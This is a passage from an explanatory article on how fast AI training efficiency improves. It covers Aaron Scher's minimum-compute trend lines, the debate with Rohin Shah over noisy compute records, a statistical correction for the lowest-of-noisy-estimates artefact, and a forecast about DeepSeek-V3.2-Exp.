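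The difference comes mostly from how fast capability grew. METR's horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while 0.60 capability units a year corresponds to a doubling in less than four months. In the Rosetta data, growth also sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and the earlier rate corresponds to a doubling every 6.4 months. If k and compute growth stayed the same, the yearly efficiency gain would have risen from 1.5 times to 11 times (own calculation). Some of that rise may be unrecorded compute, because all the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, and their compute records may omit part of the reinforcement learning.

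In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho updated his best guess to a tenfold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, counting post-training compute as well. This is a rough judgement based on several studies. He doubts that algorithms alone could have improved so much, since that rate would make training DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than training GPT-2 almost six years earlier. He thinks better training data explain much of the gain.

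Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its work on the subject up to September 2026, includes no newer fit of the two-step method, but it also omits the Rosetta paper itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, yet assumes that effective compute grows only about tenfold a year. Multiplying the estimate by the paper's own figure of fourfold annual growth in training compute would give 24-fold growth, so its forecast already discounts the estimate heavily.

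## The cheapest model at each capability level: gains of 16 to 60 times a year

The two-step method relies on a slope estimated from only a dozen Llama models. A simpler method is to find the lowest training compute that has reached each level of performance and measure how fast that minimum falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The minimum fell 16-fold a year by one average and 57-fold by another, compared with the roughly threefold a year that Ho and colleagues found for 2012–2023.

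Scher calls this quantity catch-up algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly other developers can match a capability with less compute after someone first reaches it. He distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is how much the leading models improve at a given compute budget because of better algorithms. The two can differ a lot because developers who are catching up already know the capability is achievable and may be able to train on a stronger model's output.

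### How the lines are drawn

Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index averaged ten benchmarks. He set a threshold every five points on the index. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it in order of release and kept only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The main analysis includes only models whose compute records are labeled Confident or Likely.

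| Score needed | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Period of the line | Yearly fall in compute | Total fall along the line (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16 times | 2.9 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70 times | 2.0 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11 times | 2.4 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9 times | 2.2 |
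| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210 times | 2.3 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17 times | 0.9 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 26 times | 0.9 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 16 times | 0.8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb – Sep 2025 | 30,000 times | 2.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 2 times | under 0.1 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 11 times | 0.1 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 6 times | 0.1 |

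*(The last column is an own calculation from the slopes and dates.)*

The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16 times. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, choosing the weights by his own judgement. He gave less weight to the lowest two levels, because few people still test very weak models, and none to the top levels, which had only weeks of data. The weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57 times, rounded up to 60 in the title.

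The line at 45 raises that mean a great deal. Without it, the weighted mean would be 25 times a year (own calculation). The line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the figures in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Grok 3 used 14 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (own calculation). Scher points out that algorithms did not improve that much in a week. If Anthropic had released its model first, Grok 3 would not be on the line.

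The twelve slopes are also not independent. Three of the lines end on 15 July 2025 and five on 10 September 2025, so one very cheap model is probably the last point on several lines.

### What Scher did about errors in compute

An early version of the analysis used Epoch AI's figures unchanged and gave rates such as 200 times a year. These rates were too high because a couple of capable models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, had wrong compute records. Scher then looked up the models that moved the lines most and confirmed or changed their figures. This check can catch underestimates of compute but not overestimates, because a model with an overestimated figure doesn't reach the line, so nobody has a reason to examine it.

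He also repeated the analysis with stricter and looser limits on the quality of the records:

| Records included | Weighted mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Confident only | 47 times a year | 13 times a year |
| Confident and Likely | 57 times | 16 times |
| All, including Speculative | 55 times | 70 times |

The individual lines are less stable than the weighted mean. With only Confident records, the rate at a score of 5 drops from 16 to 3 times a year and the rate at 10 drops from 70 to 1.2, while the rate at 20 rises from 9 to 40. With Speculative records included, the line at 50 falls by a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁶ a year, but this doesn't affect the weighted mean because that level has no weight. The line at 50 starts with Grok 4 in July 2025. It would have started five months earlier with Claude 3.7 Sonnet if that model had scored 50 instead of 49.9.

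GPT-4 starts the four lowest lines. Epoch AI's documentation gives it as an example of a Speculative estimate, but the database presumably had a better grade for it, because the filter would otherwise have removed it. GPT-4 scores 21.5, and it starts these lines partly because the weaker models that had already passed the lowest threshold, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo with a score of 8.3, had no usable compute figure. Scher notes that starting the lines for scores of 5, 10 and 15 at GPT-4 makes their slopes misleadingly steep.

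As a last check, he removed one model at a time from each line, worked out the new record-setters and refitted. At 30, the rate stayed between 14 and 26 times a year. At 40 it ranged from 9 to 17,000 times, and at 10 from 1.2 times to 10 million times. The lowest rate was about 8 times a year or more in every line except the one at 10. This is fairly good evidence that no single model creates the fast trend, but the check doesn't test for a bias that affects all the record-setters together.

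### The dispute over expensive models

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the results. He said it was widely believed that their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Catching up with such models is easy, and Shah wanted separate estimates for catching up with them and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

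Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but he still thought the fall in the mean was large for two data points and suspected that only one of them had caused it. He was probably right about that, because removing Grok 3 lowers the slope at 45 from 4.48 to 3.52 orders of magnitude a year, which alone brings the weighted mean down to 44 (own calculation).

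Shah also objected to the spread of the results. The method can only give values of 1 or more, and its outputs ranged from a low of 1.15 to a high of 2.65 × 10¹⁶. He thought this showed that the method is unreliable, and especially that it is too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to doubt any particular number, but that even the low results were mostly above the 3 times a year he had previously believed. His overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Shah agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up progress.

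They also discussed closed models, many of which are missing because nobody has a good compute estimate for them. Scher's example was OpenAI's o1, which would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, making the line at 45 flatter. Shah expected missing models to make the measured rate too low in general. Both effects are possible, because leaving out a model near the start of a line makes it too steep and leaving out one near the end makes it too flat.

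In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues put nearly the same method in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. Scher found this unconvincing because their preferred method takes its slope from 12 models, while the appendix uses more. But the number of models on each line matters more than the number in the whole sample. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an example in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute, about a month after Grok 4's release, which implies a spurious gain of 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year.

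### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Even if every model at some level had used the same compute, the recorded minimum would still fall over time. Write m for the logarithm (base 10) of that compute and s for the standard deviation of the errors in the records. The first model's record is right on average. When a second model arrives, the minimum is the lower of two noisy values, which is on average 0.56 s below m. With n models, the average minimum is

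m − cₙ × s

where cₙ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three models, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals for its grades imply that s is 0.29 orders of magnitude for Confident records and 0.61 for Likely ones. Going from one candidate to ten therefore produces a spurious fall of 0.45 orders of magnitude with Confident records and 0.94 with Likely ones (own calculation). In the table above, the lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40 fall by 0.8 to 0.9 orders of magnitude in total, so ten models with equal training compute and Likely records could produce the whole fall without any progress. The longer lines fall by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, which noise alone could not produce.

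Real models differ in compute, and this makes the artefact smaller. If some candidates really used far less compute than others, the record usually goes to one of them and not to a model that merely has a large error. Suppose true compute varies among the candidates with a standard deviation of τ. The recorded values then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²), and the error adds

cₙ × (√(τ² + s²) − τ)

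to the fall in the minimum. For Likely records and ten candidates, the spurious part is 0.94 when τ is zero, 0.44 when it is half an order of magnitude and 0.26 when it is one.

Dividing the spurious fall by the length of each line and subtracting the result from the slope gives a rough correction. The next table applies it to the nine lines to which Scher gave weight, assuming ten candidates for each and classical errors:

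| Grade of all records | True spread among candidates (orders of magnitude) | Spurious fall (orders of magnitude) | Corrected median | Corrected weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no error | any | 0 | 17 times a year | 57 times a year |
| Confident | 0 | 0.45 | 7 times | 19 times |
| Confident | 0.5 | 0.12 | 14 times | 42 times |
| Confident | 1 | 0.06 | 15 times | 49 times |
| Likely | 0 | 0.94 | 4 times | 6 times |
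| Likely | 0.5 | 0.44 | 7 times | 19 times |
| Likely | 1 | 0.26 | 10 times | 30 times |

*(Own calculation.)*

The rows with no true spread are extreme cases, because developers clearly do differ. The sample mixes Confident and Likely records, so with a spread of half an order of magnitude the median would be between 7 and 14 times a year. The calculation also leaves out Scher's checks on the record-setters, which should have removed some of the worst underestimates. The artefact could therefore account for a sizeable part of the measured rate, but probably not for the whole gap between 3 and 16.

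His leave-one-out test cannot detect the problem, because removing the lowest of ten noisy estimates leaves the second lowest as the new minimum. If the true values are equal, that estimate is still 1.00 standard deviation too low on average.

The artefact comes only from classical errors. With Berkson errors, a low record is right on average.

More candidates can lower the minimum even when every record is exact. If algorithms don't improve but true compute varies between models with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the lowest-compute model of ten uses on average 0.77 orders of magnitude less than the first (own calculation). This saving is real and matters for knowing how little compute a capability requires, but it slows, since the next ten candidates would lower the minimum by only another 0.16 orders of magnitude. Short trend lines at new capability levels are the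 most exposed to both effects, and Scher's data cover less than a year at those levels.

### Reasons why the true rate could be high

One comparison in Scher's data hardly depends on uncertain compute records. Alibaba published the sizes of Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B and details of their training, so Scher could count the operations himself. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher on the index 7.5 months later. This is an 11-fold fall, or 47-fold a year (own calculation). The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Scher picked the newer one partly because he expected it to be especially efficient.

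Qwen3-30B-A3B is a reasoning model, and it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Extra compute at run time therefore offsets some of the saving in training compute. Shah objected that training compute is a poor measure of cost for such models. Scher thinks the cost of running a model is usually too small to matter when the concern is whether someone can do something dangerous with it. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain, because the two models were also very close in ability before post-training.

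Distillation is another reason to expect fast catch-up. The main analysis in the Rosetta paper leaves out models known to be distilled, whereas Scher keeps them, because developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. Keeping them is better for estimating how soon a capability will spread, but it means the count omits the teacher's compute. Scher's figures also mostly leave out post-training compute, which he believes is below 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models.

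The method can find steep falls even when the inputs are exact. Scher applied it to the price per token, which developers publish, and found falls of 82 times a year by the weighted mean and 37 by the median. Errors in compute estimates don't affect these figures, but the figures overstate efficiency gains because hardware also gets cheaper and newer models use more tokens per answer. He defers to a study that adjusted for both and found gains of about 3 times a year for open models, and he treats price trends as a small reason to expect training efficiency gains below the range of 20 to 60 times a year.

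According to Shah, the rate could also be too high because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Many older models also have only an estimated score on the index, and Artificial Analysis doesn't explain its method for estimating them. Scher found similar rates with models from July 2024 onwards, which mostly have measured scores. The median was 17 times a year and the weighted mean was 71.

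### Reception in 2026 and the forecast

A search in October 2026 found no repeat of the analysis with newer models. Anson Ho lists the analysis among the existing estimates in his February newsletter for Epoch AI, but says that lines through a few points are very noisy. He prefers the median across lines and treats results like 30,000 times a year as dubious outliers.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithmic progress, with Scher's weighted mean as the upper end. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) assumes that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or 6.3 times a year (own calculation). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out Scher's estimate and averages four others, with half the weight on inference prices,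 for a baseline of 2.5 times a year (own conversion from 0.92 in natural logarithms). Its analysis requires the efficiency of running models, so a training estimate would not fit its purpose very well.

Scher also made a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. He predicted that a year later the least compute used to train any model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. He offered to bet on it, but Shah thought a bet would take too long to settle and instead predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 13 times less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used, with an interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Shah added that the quantity they were forecasting would tend to overstate catch-up progress as he understands it.

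The forecast date has passed, but Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index, so current scores can't show whether the forecast was right. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. Artificial Analysis made the coding tasks harder again in version 4.3, three weeks before the forecast date, and version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations. A score of 65 now means something quite different than it did in 2025. Checking the forecast would require running the old tests on the cheap models of 2026.

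Epoch AI's capability index might serve as a substitute. According to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, the model ranked 10th of 142 at release and now ranks 100th of 242. Dozens of models have passed it, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of them was trained with as little as 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If one appeared to be, its estimate would need checking, because the model that appears to have used the least compute is also the most likely to have had its compute underestimated.
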